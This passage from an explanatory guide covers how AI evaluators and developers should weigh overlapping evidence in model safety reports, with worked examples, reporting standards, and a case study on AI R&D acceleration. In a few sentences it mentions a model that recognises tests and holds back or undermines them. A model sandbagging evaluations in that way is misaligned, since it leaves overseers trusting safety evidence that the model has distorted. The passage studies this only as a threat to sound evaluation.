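If the estimates were independent, the formula would add 1/V₁ and 1/V₂ without weights. Because the weights sum to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the variance unchanged. Whatever the correlation, the combined variance is never too small, provided the original variances were not too small.

For a single quantity, covariance intersection gives the smallest variance when all the weight goes to the more precise estimate. The method is more useful when tests measure several things. Suppose one test measures protocol skills with a standard error of 4 points and virology with a standard error of 8, while another test does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a standard error of about 5 points for each skill. Assuming independence would give 3.6, which could be much too low. A related method, split covariance intersection,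 treats part of the error as independent and the rest as having an unknown correlation. This suits tests with separate tasks and a shared grader, because the errors from task selection are independent even if the grading errors are not.

### What is lost by counting each source once

The simplest remedy is to use one result per source and ignore the rest. To measure how much is lost by doing this, Shao and colleagues built a problem with a known answer. Two sources each issue three reports on whether a hidden statement is true. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source. They could then calculate the exact probability a perfect reasoner would assign to the statement and compare it with the results of simpler rules.

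The table gives the exact number of independent reports that would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source. The last three columns show each rule's average squared distance from the exact probability.

| Correlation | Exact weight | Count every report | Keep each source's earliest | Take each source's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
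| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Counting each source once is right only when its reports are copies of each other. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much evidence as an independent one, and the third adds less than a fifth. Counting the source once discards both, and at that correlation, keeping only the earliest report is worse than counting them all. An error of 0.045 is large because it corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

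The majority rule does much better because it doesn't depend on which report arrived first. An evaluator who wants a single verdict from one source's three dependent results should therefore use what most of them found. If she uses the first result, a source that controls the order of its reports can control the verdict.

At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, the effective-number formula gives weights of 1.9 and 1.4, slightly above the exact weights. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, while each of these reports is either right or wrong, but it is still a good approximation here.

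### When language models combine the evidence

Developers who use a language model to help draft a model report also need to know how the language model weighs overlapping findings. Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 versions of their problem to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompts stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were. The researchers then repeated the problems, telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source.

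Without the instruction, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two problems, and Sol in all but one. When given the instruction, both followed it exactly, which made their answers worse whenever the reports were not fully dependent. With independent reports, their average squared error rose by 0.044, nearly the full increase expected from following the instruction.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When three reports were effectively copies, it treated them as about 2.9 independent ones. The instruction made its answers worse at correlations of 0 and 0.3 but better at 0.6 and 1. Luna's answers stayed too close to the prior probability. The instruction improved them when the reports were independent, although Luna rarely followed it exactly. Two smaller open-weight models also overcounted, treating three copies as 3.4 and 5.5 independent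 reports.

A developer therefore cannot judge such an instruction by whether the model follows it. It was safer to tell the model that copies add nothing and that it should neither overcount nor undercount different reports from one source. This did almost no harm to any of the four main models, although the stricter instruction helped Haiku more when dependence was high.

The near-perfect scores also relied on information that a real report seldom contains. In a follow-up that described dependence only in words and withheld some of the other details, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when they had the numbers. If a model helps to draft a report, the evaluator should give it the register and her estimate of the dependence, then check how it combined the findings.

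### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate arguments, which they call legs, so that one can hold if the other fails. The safety case for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used this structure. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

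Each leg of the argument has some evidence and an assumption, for example that the test conditions match real use. Let a be the doubt that remains about the claim when the assumption is true, and p the probability that the assumption is false. If the claim is false whenever the assumption is false, the total doubt is a(1 − p) + p. When a and p are both 10%, the total doubt is 19%, so one leg gives 81% confidence.

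For two legs, let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously suppose that two sound legs are no better than one, which makes the doubt a(1 − r) + r. If the assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence is 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%, so the second leg adds nothing. Independent assumptions would give 97.2% on the more optimistic view that two sound legs make the claim certain.

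More evidence of the same kind reduces the statistical doubt about a result, but not the doubt about the assumptions behind it. For example, if the test conditions were realistic, a system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure can be said with 99% confidence to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. A 1% doubt about whether the conditions were realistic raises the total doubt from 1% to about 2%, and more tests under the same conditions cannot remove that added doubt.

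Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent, because finding one false suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well. They point out that even physicists, with laboratories around the world checking each other's work, were overconfident about physical constants for more than a century. But engineers can sometimes choose a second leg for an argument whose weaknesses differ from those of the first. An AI evaluator might combine an automatically graded test with a trial in which novices do practical laboratory work. A faulty grader would not affect the trial, although a model that recognised both as tests could still undermine both.

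*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument with two legs, one based on testing software and the other on proving that it meets its specification. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given about 0.014, a third of the doubt the model found.

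Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a successful proof lowered confidence. In one, successful testing alone gave a confidence of 0.9996, but adding the proof reduced it to 0.967. As with the third pass from the unchecked grader, good results can come from a safe system or from a faulty standard for judging it, and more good results can make the second explanation more likely. They doubt that real experts would hold the beliefs needed for this example, but it shows that knowing the strength of each leg alone isn't enough to work out the strength of a two-legged argument.

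AI safety cases raise a related problem when a conclusion requires several claims to all be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treated the claims in part of a cyber misuse argument as independent, and warns that the calculated confidence can fall towards zero in a realistic case. For example, ten independent claims with 95% confidence each give 60% together. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the correct figure is higher, up to 95%. Assuming independence can therefore make this kind of argument look too weak, although it makes an argument with two alternative lines of support look too strong.

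The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence. It also reports advice from Bloomfield and Rushby to make probabilities part of the argument itself where possible, because a calculation applied from outside treats every argument the same way. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method for calculating confidence based on how an argument breaks its claims into smaller ones. An evaluator could follow Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier advice by making a single claim about two tests that share a grader, with one likelihood ratio for both. Someone who knows the tests would then account for the dependence before anyone combined that claim with others.

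### How little a clean result can weigh

Correcting for overlap cannot make weak evidence strong. Kaur's ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produced no harmful output, is one case of a general formula. If the two hypotheses are a harm rate of p and a rate half as high, the likelihood ratio for n clean and independent prompts is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table applies this to a benchmark of 520 prompts and shows how many clean prompts would reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold.

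| Higher harm rate | Likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

A clean result is strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones. In every case, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That bound could be reassuring for mildly offensive answers but not for instructions that might help someone cause a catastrophe.

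Related prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4 and they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The ratio for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 then rises from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur calls this use of the design effect a rough approximation and recommends modeling the clusters statistically in the final analysis.

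A skilled attack can provide much more information than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Matching that would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the method also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 2/3, because failure is only somewhat more likely with an acceptable model than with a dangerous one. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make an attack informative.

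To estimate the first rate, the team must test its method on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. The estimate can be too high if the model under evaluation recognises tests and holds back while the reference model does not. The failed campaign would then be weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests, and repeating it could give the same false reassurance.

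## Writing and reviewing the report

An evaluator can weigh overlapping results correctly and still mislead readers by joining them with "also", which can make them sound like separate evidence. Readers see only the text, so if a report describes one score in three ways, they may count it as three results.

### What to state about the evidence

Most of the information readers need is already in the evidence register. The evaluator's task is to put it beside the conclusion it supports.

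The report should say where each hypothesis came from, which usually takes one sentence. "We tested network attacks because our policy requires it" describes a very different starting point from "We tested network attacks because the model did unusually well on them in April." In the second case, the report should also give the number of other areas the team looked at in April.

A column in the results table can show whether each result is exploratory or confirmatory, with a separate entry for each hypothesis. If nobody wrote the hypothesis down before the test, the evaluator should call the result exploratory, because readers cannot check that she had it beforehand.

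The evaluator describes each set of results in full only once, where it first supports a conclusion. After that, she refers back to it ("the protocol score above") and avoids words such as "confirms" that would make it sound new.

The writer should say which lines of evidence overlap and how. "Tests A and B have different questions but the same grader" is much more useful than "some of our tests are related". If she has estimated how strongly the errors are correlated, she should give the range. If her colleagues disagree about the estimate, she can report the conclusion under each view.

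A conclusion's most influential source is the set of results whose removal would change the conclusion most. Checking the conclusion without that source means removing the results themselves, not just one line of evidence that cites them. Suppose three lines of evidence all rely on one score with a likelihood ratio of 4. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 64 and raises a probability of 10% to 88%. Deleting one line lowers the probability to 64%, which makes the conclusion look fairly robust. Deleting the score returns the probability to 10%.

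When the sources are dependent, she should recalculate from the remaining results, because dividing the combined ratio by the removed result's ratio gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example of two biology tests with an unchecked grader, each pass had a ratio of 4 and the two together had 5.8. Removing one pass leaves 4, but dividing 5.8 by 4 would give only about 1.5.

### One benchmark counted three times

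Here is an invented paragraph from a developer's model report:

> "Several independent lines of evidence show that the model does not cross our biology threshold. It answered only 19 of 50 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. It also performed far below human experts, who averaged 62%. Finally, an external review supported our assessment. We are therefore highly confident that the model would give novices little help."

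All three lines rely on the same 19 correct answers. The experts' scores are separate data, but they describe the experts. They help the developer interpret the 38% score, so they are already part of that score's likelihood ratio. The external reviewers read the developer's results and ran no tests themselves.

Suppose the score has a ratio of 1/4 and the developer began at 10%. Counting it once gives 2.7%, while counting it three times gives 0.2%. A corrected version might read:

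> "Our policy requires us to test every new model on laboratory troubleshooting. In May, before the test, we registered that a score below 45% would count against the hypothesis that the model crosses our biology threshold, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. We chose 45% after seeing that human experts averaged 62%. In June, the model answered 19 of 50 questions correctly (38%), which is a confirmatory result. External reviewers checked our scoring but ran no tests, so we do not count their review as a further result. Our estimated probability that the model crosses the threshold falls from 10% to about 3%. Without this test, it would still be 10%."

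If the reviewers regraded the answers and found no mistakes, the developer could reasonably give the score a somewhat stronger ratio. That would improve the estimate of the result's weight, but the report would still have only one result.

### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to covering these points. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, and a report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each.

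One criterion requires the report to state, at a minimum, whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability ("rule in") or lacks it ("rule out"). For full credit, the report must give the score ranges, briefly justify them, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level skill, because human novices score 60%. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill. A developer who later cited a score of 65% as proof of expert-level skill would be giving it more weight than the stated ranges allow.

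Criterion 6(ii) applies to the overall conclusion. A report meets the minimum, worth half a point, by stating what results or other evidence could have significantly changed that conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the evaluators pre-registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, the criterion gives full credit even if the report says they did not, which fits the standard's purpose of grading the reporting rather than the evaluations.

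A report must also explain how much each evaluation contributed to the conclusion, but a simple counting rule is enough, such as "the model crosses the threshold if it reaches the mark in 3 of 5 evaluations". The standard's own example requires at least three of these five conditions for a higher risk rating:

- the model beats the human expert average on two or more benchmarks;
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points;
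- attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time;
- internal testers find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

A counting rule works best when the conditions are independent. Suppose a dangerous model meets each of five conditions 80% of the time and a harmless model 20% of the time. If the conditions are independent, a dangerous model meets at least three of them 94% of the time and a harmless one 6% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of about 16. But if the internal testers and the expert panel simply follow the benchmark scores, those three conditions are always met or missed together, so they alone determine whether the count reaches three. The likelihood ratio then falls to 4, the same as for one condition.

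This can easily happen. Another of the standard's model passages lists a panel of government experts as a source of evidence beyond the formal evaluations, because the panel "independently confirmed our risk categorization based on the evaluation results and internal testing". The experts may have caught errors of interpretation, and the passage describes their contribution as minor, but their agreement relies on results the passage has already listed.

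None of the 28 criteria requires a report to disclose overlap between its sources. A developer could meet all of them and still count a benchmark three times, although meeting them would make a careful reader more likely to notice.

A different approach is to build the tracing into a database. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform that collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The platform places every score on a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite such as an index, a benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and a scoring rule. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy score that Artificial Analysis published for the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. It also matches different names for the same model or benchmark.

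If two claims about a model lead to the same path, a reviewer should check whether they come from the same run. They often will, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. The platform labels results as coming from the developer or a third party, but relies on what the source declares.

The framework behind the platform includes pre-registering an evaluation's design and deciding its protocol before the run. The platform leaves these commitments to separate pre-registration systems and has a field for linking to them, which was empty for every benchmark. This may partly reflect where the platform gets its data, so it does not prove that nobody pre-registers. None of the platform's four automatic signals shows when two lines of evidence in a model report share results.

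**The EU Code of Practice.** The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting explain in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Developers who sign it send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they release a model. The report must include:

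- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods of testing, scoring and elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The last item resembles criterion 6(ii), but it concerns future events, such as attackers finding a better way to use the model, rather than results that the evaluators could have obtained and didn't. The Code's safety and security chapter requires neither pre-registration nor disclosure of overlap.

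The chapter usually requires testing by "independent external" evaluators, whom it defines as free from the developer's control and without financial, operational or management ties to the developer. An outside team can meet this definition while using the developer's tasks and grader, so its evidence may not be independent of the developer's. The chapter also endorses sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which saves effort but makes evaluators more likely to make the same errors.

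**Guidance from NIST.** In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on its draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The draft offers voluntary practices, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A second draft, AI 200-2, is about designing customised evaluations. Comments on it were due by 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

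*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on AI 800-2. It recommends that evaluators set their objectives before a test and refer to them in the report. If they refine the method during testing, they should document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. That record would help a reader decide whether a result is exploratory. However, the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, which is when double-counting happens.

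### When a new report updates an old one

Under the EU Code, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. They could count the old results again in each update.

An earlier report's conclusion already reflects its results, so only new evidence should change it. Suppose a developer's first report raises a probability from 10% to 31% because of a biology score with a likelihood ratio of 4. A later trial with novices has a likelihood ratio of 2. In the second report, the developer should multiply the odds behind the 31% by 2, which gives 47%. If the developer instead starts from 31% and updates on "all our evidence to date", it applies a ratio of 8, which counts the biology score twice and gives 78%.

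If each six-monthly report counted the old score again, the probability would rise from 31% to 97% within 18 months without any new evidence.

The developer can check an update by calculating it twice, first from the last conclusion using only the new results, then from the original 10% using every result once. Both calculations should give 47%. If they don't, the team has missed or repeated some evidence, or changed its view of an old result without saying so.

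| What the new report contains | How it should affect the last conclusion |
|---|---|
| An old result, quoted again | Not at all |
| The same tasks, run again on the same model | Usually only a little |
| New tasks on the same model | By their ratio, given what earlier results showed |
| A correction to an old result | Replace the old ratio with the corrected one |
| Results for a changed model | First decide how far the old conclusion still applies |

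For example, suppose the developer finds mistakes in the answer key for its biology test, and the corrected score has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4. The combined ratio for the test and the trial falls from 8 to 3, and the probability drops from 47% to 25%. The mistakes in the key are new information, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

When each update covers the whole period so far, it repeats evidence from earlier updates. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a detectable incident in 20% of six-month periods and a safe model never would. The likelihood ratio for dangerous versus safe is then 0.8 after six months without an incident and 0.64 after twelve. If the first update reports six clean months and the second reports twelve, the second contains only six new months. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.64 would count the first six months twice.

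The Code requires each update to include a changelog describing how and why the report changed. A developer could use it to mark each result as new, corrected or carried forward, and to state the conclusion before and after the update. If the earlier report contained only a verbal verdict such as "low risk", the developer should list the results behind that verdict before adding new evidence.

A new model needs its own estimate, although the developer may start from its conclusion about the previous model. Under the Code, for example, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.

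Each of these models depends on the evidence about its reference model, so five reports that use the same reference are not five separate findings of safety. The Code partly accounts for this by giving the developer six months to find another reference model, or to do the work it had skipped, if the first one loses its status.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls a related danger "ratcheting", in which comparisons with ever more capable models hide a worrying level of ability. If every model may score one point more than its predecessor, ten releases can add ten points without any report finding a significant change. The Code limits this by requiring that a reference model either went through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.

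### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should start with the conclusion, mark each phrase that appears to add evidence, such as "also", "independently" or "consistent with", and then trace each one to the test runs behind it. The table lists wording that should prompt a closer look.

| Possible fault | Sign in the text | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An exploratory result serves as confirmation | The hypothesis names the subtest with the highest score | When did you write it down, and what else had you looked at? |
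| One result has two names | Two sources give the same score or the same number of tasks | Who ran each test? |
| An index and its component both count | A composite score stands beside one of its benchmarks | What does the composite add? |
| A review counts as a test | "External experts agreed with our assessment" | What had they read, and what did they run? |
| Results share a source of error | "Independent" tests use one grader or one set of prompts | How would a fault in it affect each score? |
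| The team set the threshold afterwards | The score falls just on the convenient side of an undated line | Where is the dated record? |
| Repeated attempts count as separate tasks | The margin of error is too small for the number of tasks | Did you allow for repeated attempts? |
| Old results count again | "Our findings to date" or "continues to show" | Which results are new since the last report? |
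| A precaution counts as evidence | "We already treat the model as high risk" | What led to that decision? |
| Nobody can tell which result matters | "Taken together" or "the totality of the evidence" | What would you conclude without the strongest source? |

These signs can have innocent explanations. If a model has a true success rate of 38% on two separate sets of 50 tasks, its two scores will match exactly about 8% of the time. An exact match is still worth asking about, because real replications often differ. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 groups of comparable results from more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold.

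The reviewer should also look for double-counting that favours her own view. A reviewer who thinks a model is dangerous may check every reassuring claim and miss an alarming score that appears twice. She can reduce this risk by applying the checklist to every line of evidence before she considers the verdict.

### Time, secrecy and length

**Evaluators may object that they have no time.** Developers produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, and some past releases left only hours or days to consider the results, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard therefore includes a criterion on disclosing how long the team had. Many of the standard's criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and it comes with a three-page template.

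A team that has kept a register should be able to add a few lines about overlap quickly. A team without one can still do the most important checks before release by listing the sets of results behind the main conclusion, deleting any unsupported use of "independent", and working out what it would conclude without the strongest set. If it can't do even this, it should state in the report that nobody has checked for overlap.

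The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also lets a developer deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The interim report must justify accepting the risks but need not include the detailed results. Developers should therefore check the interim report for double-counting before sending it, because the AI Office may see the argument before it can inspect the evidence.

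**Some tasks are too hazardous to publish.** A biology question might help someone make a weapon, and publishing a test would also make it useless. But a developer can disclose overlap without revealing any content, for example by stating that tests A and B share 30 tasks and a grader. Under the STREAM standard, a developer can share details it cannot publish with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Under the EU Code, the AI Office similarly receives the full report, apart from any redactions required by national security law, while the public may get only a summary.

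The third party should answer specific questions about the evidence. One of the standard's examples cites unpublished internal tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence. Readers cannot tell whether those tests reused questions from the published benchmarks. A third party could check this and state how many tasks the tests and benchmarks share, who ran the tests, and whether the hypothesis came before them. Its statement would make the developer's description more credible but should not count as another test of the model.

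Organisations other than the developer can also run secret tests. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from model developers, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Withholding the data prevents developers from training on the test, but a report could still count the result twice.

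**The report may become too long.** The corrected biology paragraph is about twice the length of the original. Some of the added material can go in a table, and describing each result only once saves space elsewhere. The full register belongs in an appendix.

A short summary needs only a sentence such as "Three of our five tests use the same grader, and our conclusion depends mainly on the trial with novices." An editor shortening the summary should cut this sentence last. Without it, a public summary that lists five reassuring tests could give readers more confidence than the full report gives the AI Office.

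## A worked case: did AI progress speed up?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, one way for a model to cross that threshold is to automate AI research enough to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Several organisations now report that progress has sped up, and many of them rely on the same scores.

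Epoch AI found that the best models from all developers improved faster after April 2024. Anthropic and METR report that Anthropic's own models have improved faster since late 2025. METR measures that speedup against a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which falls within the period Epoch calls fast, so either claim could be true without the other.

### How the index turns benchmarks into one score

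The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. A plain average would be misleading because few models have taken every benchmark, and a model that had taken only easy ones would look strong. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In a common form of the theory, a model of capability C should score

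1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose D is 150 and a is 0.1. A model at 150 would score 50%, and a model at 160 would score 73%. But a model at 180 would score 95% and one at 190 would score 98%, so this benchmark could hardly tell the two strongest models apart. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which left the model's score uncertain.

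The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and if it had set them 40 points apart, every rate of progress would double. The ratio between two rates would stay the same, so it is a better measure of a speed-up. Using the ratio still means assuming that a ten-point gain is the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

Anthropic's version, which it calls AECI, applies Epoch's method to a larger dataset. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Models tested on benchmarks from both collections link the two, so that all scores can be placed on one scale. Anthropic says that these links are sparse and that its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's. An error in the links could change the slope of Anthropic's trend if it affected newer models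 more than older ones.

If a model scores well on both ECI and AECI, a report should not present this as two independent findings. The indexes share a method and much of their data, although Anthropic's private tests add information. The system card describes AECI as a variant of Epoch's index and doesn't claim it is independent.

Epoch AI also used a modified version of the same method to build a cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. This is evidence about one model's hacking skills, but only weak evidence about the overall pace of AI progress.

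### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic measures a speed-up with a slope ratio. It plots each of its models that beat all of its earlier models, using each model's highest-scoring configuration, and splits the series at one of them. It then fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried a split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

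An invented example shows why the choice of split matters. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. Every model's score falls exactly on a line that rises 14 points a year, except the last, which is 6 points above it.

| Where the series is split | Models in the later part | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model before the last | 2 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Two models before | 3 | 26 | 1.9 |
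| Three models before | 4 | 21 | 1.5 |

Progress was perfectly steady until the last model, so one high score produced all three ratios. A report that cited them as three tests would count that score three times. Anthropic presents its own three ratios as the range of a single measurement and notes that the trend is based on few points.

Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio was stable, and it calculated error bars from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits would share about 64% of all the benchmarks, and refitting cannot reveal an error common to the whole collection. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It concludes that the model appears to be above the old trend, that the size of the bend varies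 significantly with the method, and that nobody yet knows whether the faster trend will continue.

Anthropic treats the slope ratio mainly as a way to rule out a speed-up caused by AI. If overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. If progress has accelerated, someone still has to find the cause. The card gives "four independent reasons" for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

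- Staff who worked on the main advances said in interviews that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive.
- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it cannot show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to later models.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain.
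- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank or changed when Anthropic followed them up. The company admits some selection bias, since it followed up mainly positive claims.

These four reasons use different information. The second concerns timing, and the other three each have their own data. But those three all depend on what Anthropic's staff believed or concluded about AI's role, so a shared tendency to underrate the models' help would affect them together. They deserve somewhat less weight than three unrelated findings, though counting all three isn't double-counting.

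Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on its experience of using the model every day, rather than on any of the four. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Choosing the split after seeing the curve

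Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in the same system card that reported the bend. Unless a dated record shows that the company chose the measure before seeing the result, the result is exploratory, though the bend may still be real. Checking each new model for a bend also raises the chance of a false alarm, as the earlier search through 20 subtests did. If progress is steady and each new model has a 5% chance of looking like a bend by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight models will.

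Choosing the split by eye makes the problem worse. Suppose a team notices that the curve steepens after a certain model, splits the data there, and reports that the later slope is twice the earlier one. The team has used the same steep points to form the hypothesis and to calculate the number that seems to confirm it.

Anthropic's procedure limits this danger. Anthropic used the three preceding models, regardless of where the curve looked steepest, and published the whole range. It also repeated the analysis at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. That is the right check for the 34% problem, but it would help readers more if the card gave the result for each date.

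A stronger test is to pre-register what each explanation predicts for the next model. According to a passage quoted from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the trend up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it. Here is what three explanations predict for a new top model six months later:

| Explanation for Mythos Preview's score | Predicted distance above the old trend |
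|---|---|
| The score was high by luck | About 0 points |
| Progress jumped once, then returned to the old rate | About 6 points |
| Progress has run at twice the old rate since then | About 13 points |

If the score was lucky, Anthropic's frontier would first stall for about five months, until models on the old trend caught up with Mythos Preview.

### What the later models could test

The same passage puts Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the old trend, within the usual error. This counts against the idea that every new Anthropic model now beats the trend. But Anthropic leaves Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, and for the same reason its score does not show that the frontier has returned to its old pace. A developer can release a weaker model for many reasons, including cost, while keeping a stronger one restricted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

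A reviewer should ask the same question about Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If one of them beat all of Anthropic's earlier models, its score is a new point on the frontier, and the reviewer can use it to test whether the faster trend continued. Otherwise, the score is evidence only about that model and others like it.

The estimates of the speed-up have grown with each publication. The system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and METR estimated 1.9 in November. Each estimate of a trend reuses its earlier points, so the only new evidence is whatever was added since the previous estimate, and the three are not independent confirmations of the bend. A system card for a small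 model may add nothing new at the frontier.

METR's estimate does include new evidence. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that Anthropic's models had improved on AECI by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

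Anthropic had not finished training those three models when it reported the bend in April, so their scores could have contradicted it. The scores also help distinguish two of the explanations in the table. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

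Suppose five models arrive at three-month intervals on a trend of 15 points a year, except that the third and all later models score 6 points above it. A straight line fitted to the five rises about 22 points a year, or 1.5 times the underlying rate, even though that rate never changed. Producing METR's figure of 29 points a year would take a single step of about 12 points, roughly twice Mythos Preview's distance above the old trend. This suggests that Mythos Preview's jump could explain about half of the extra slope. The comparison is rough, because the real models did not arrive at regular intervals and the two analyses may scale the scores slightly differently.

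METR's later period begins in October 2025, so it includes Mythos Preview, whose score had already suggested a speed-up. The ratio of 1.9 is therefore partly exploratory. A cleaner test would fit the trend to models up to and including Mythos Preview, then measure how quickly later models departed from it.

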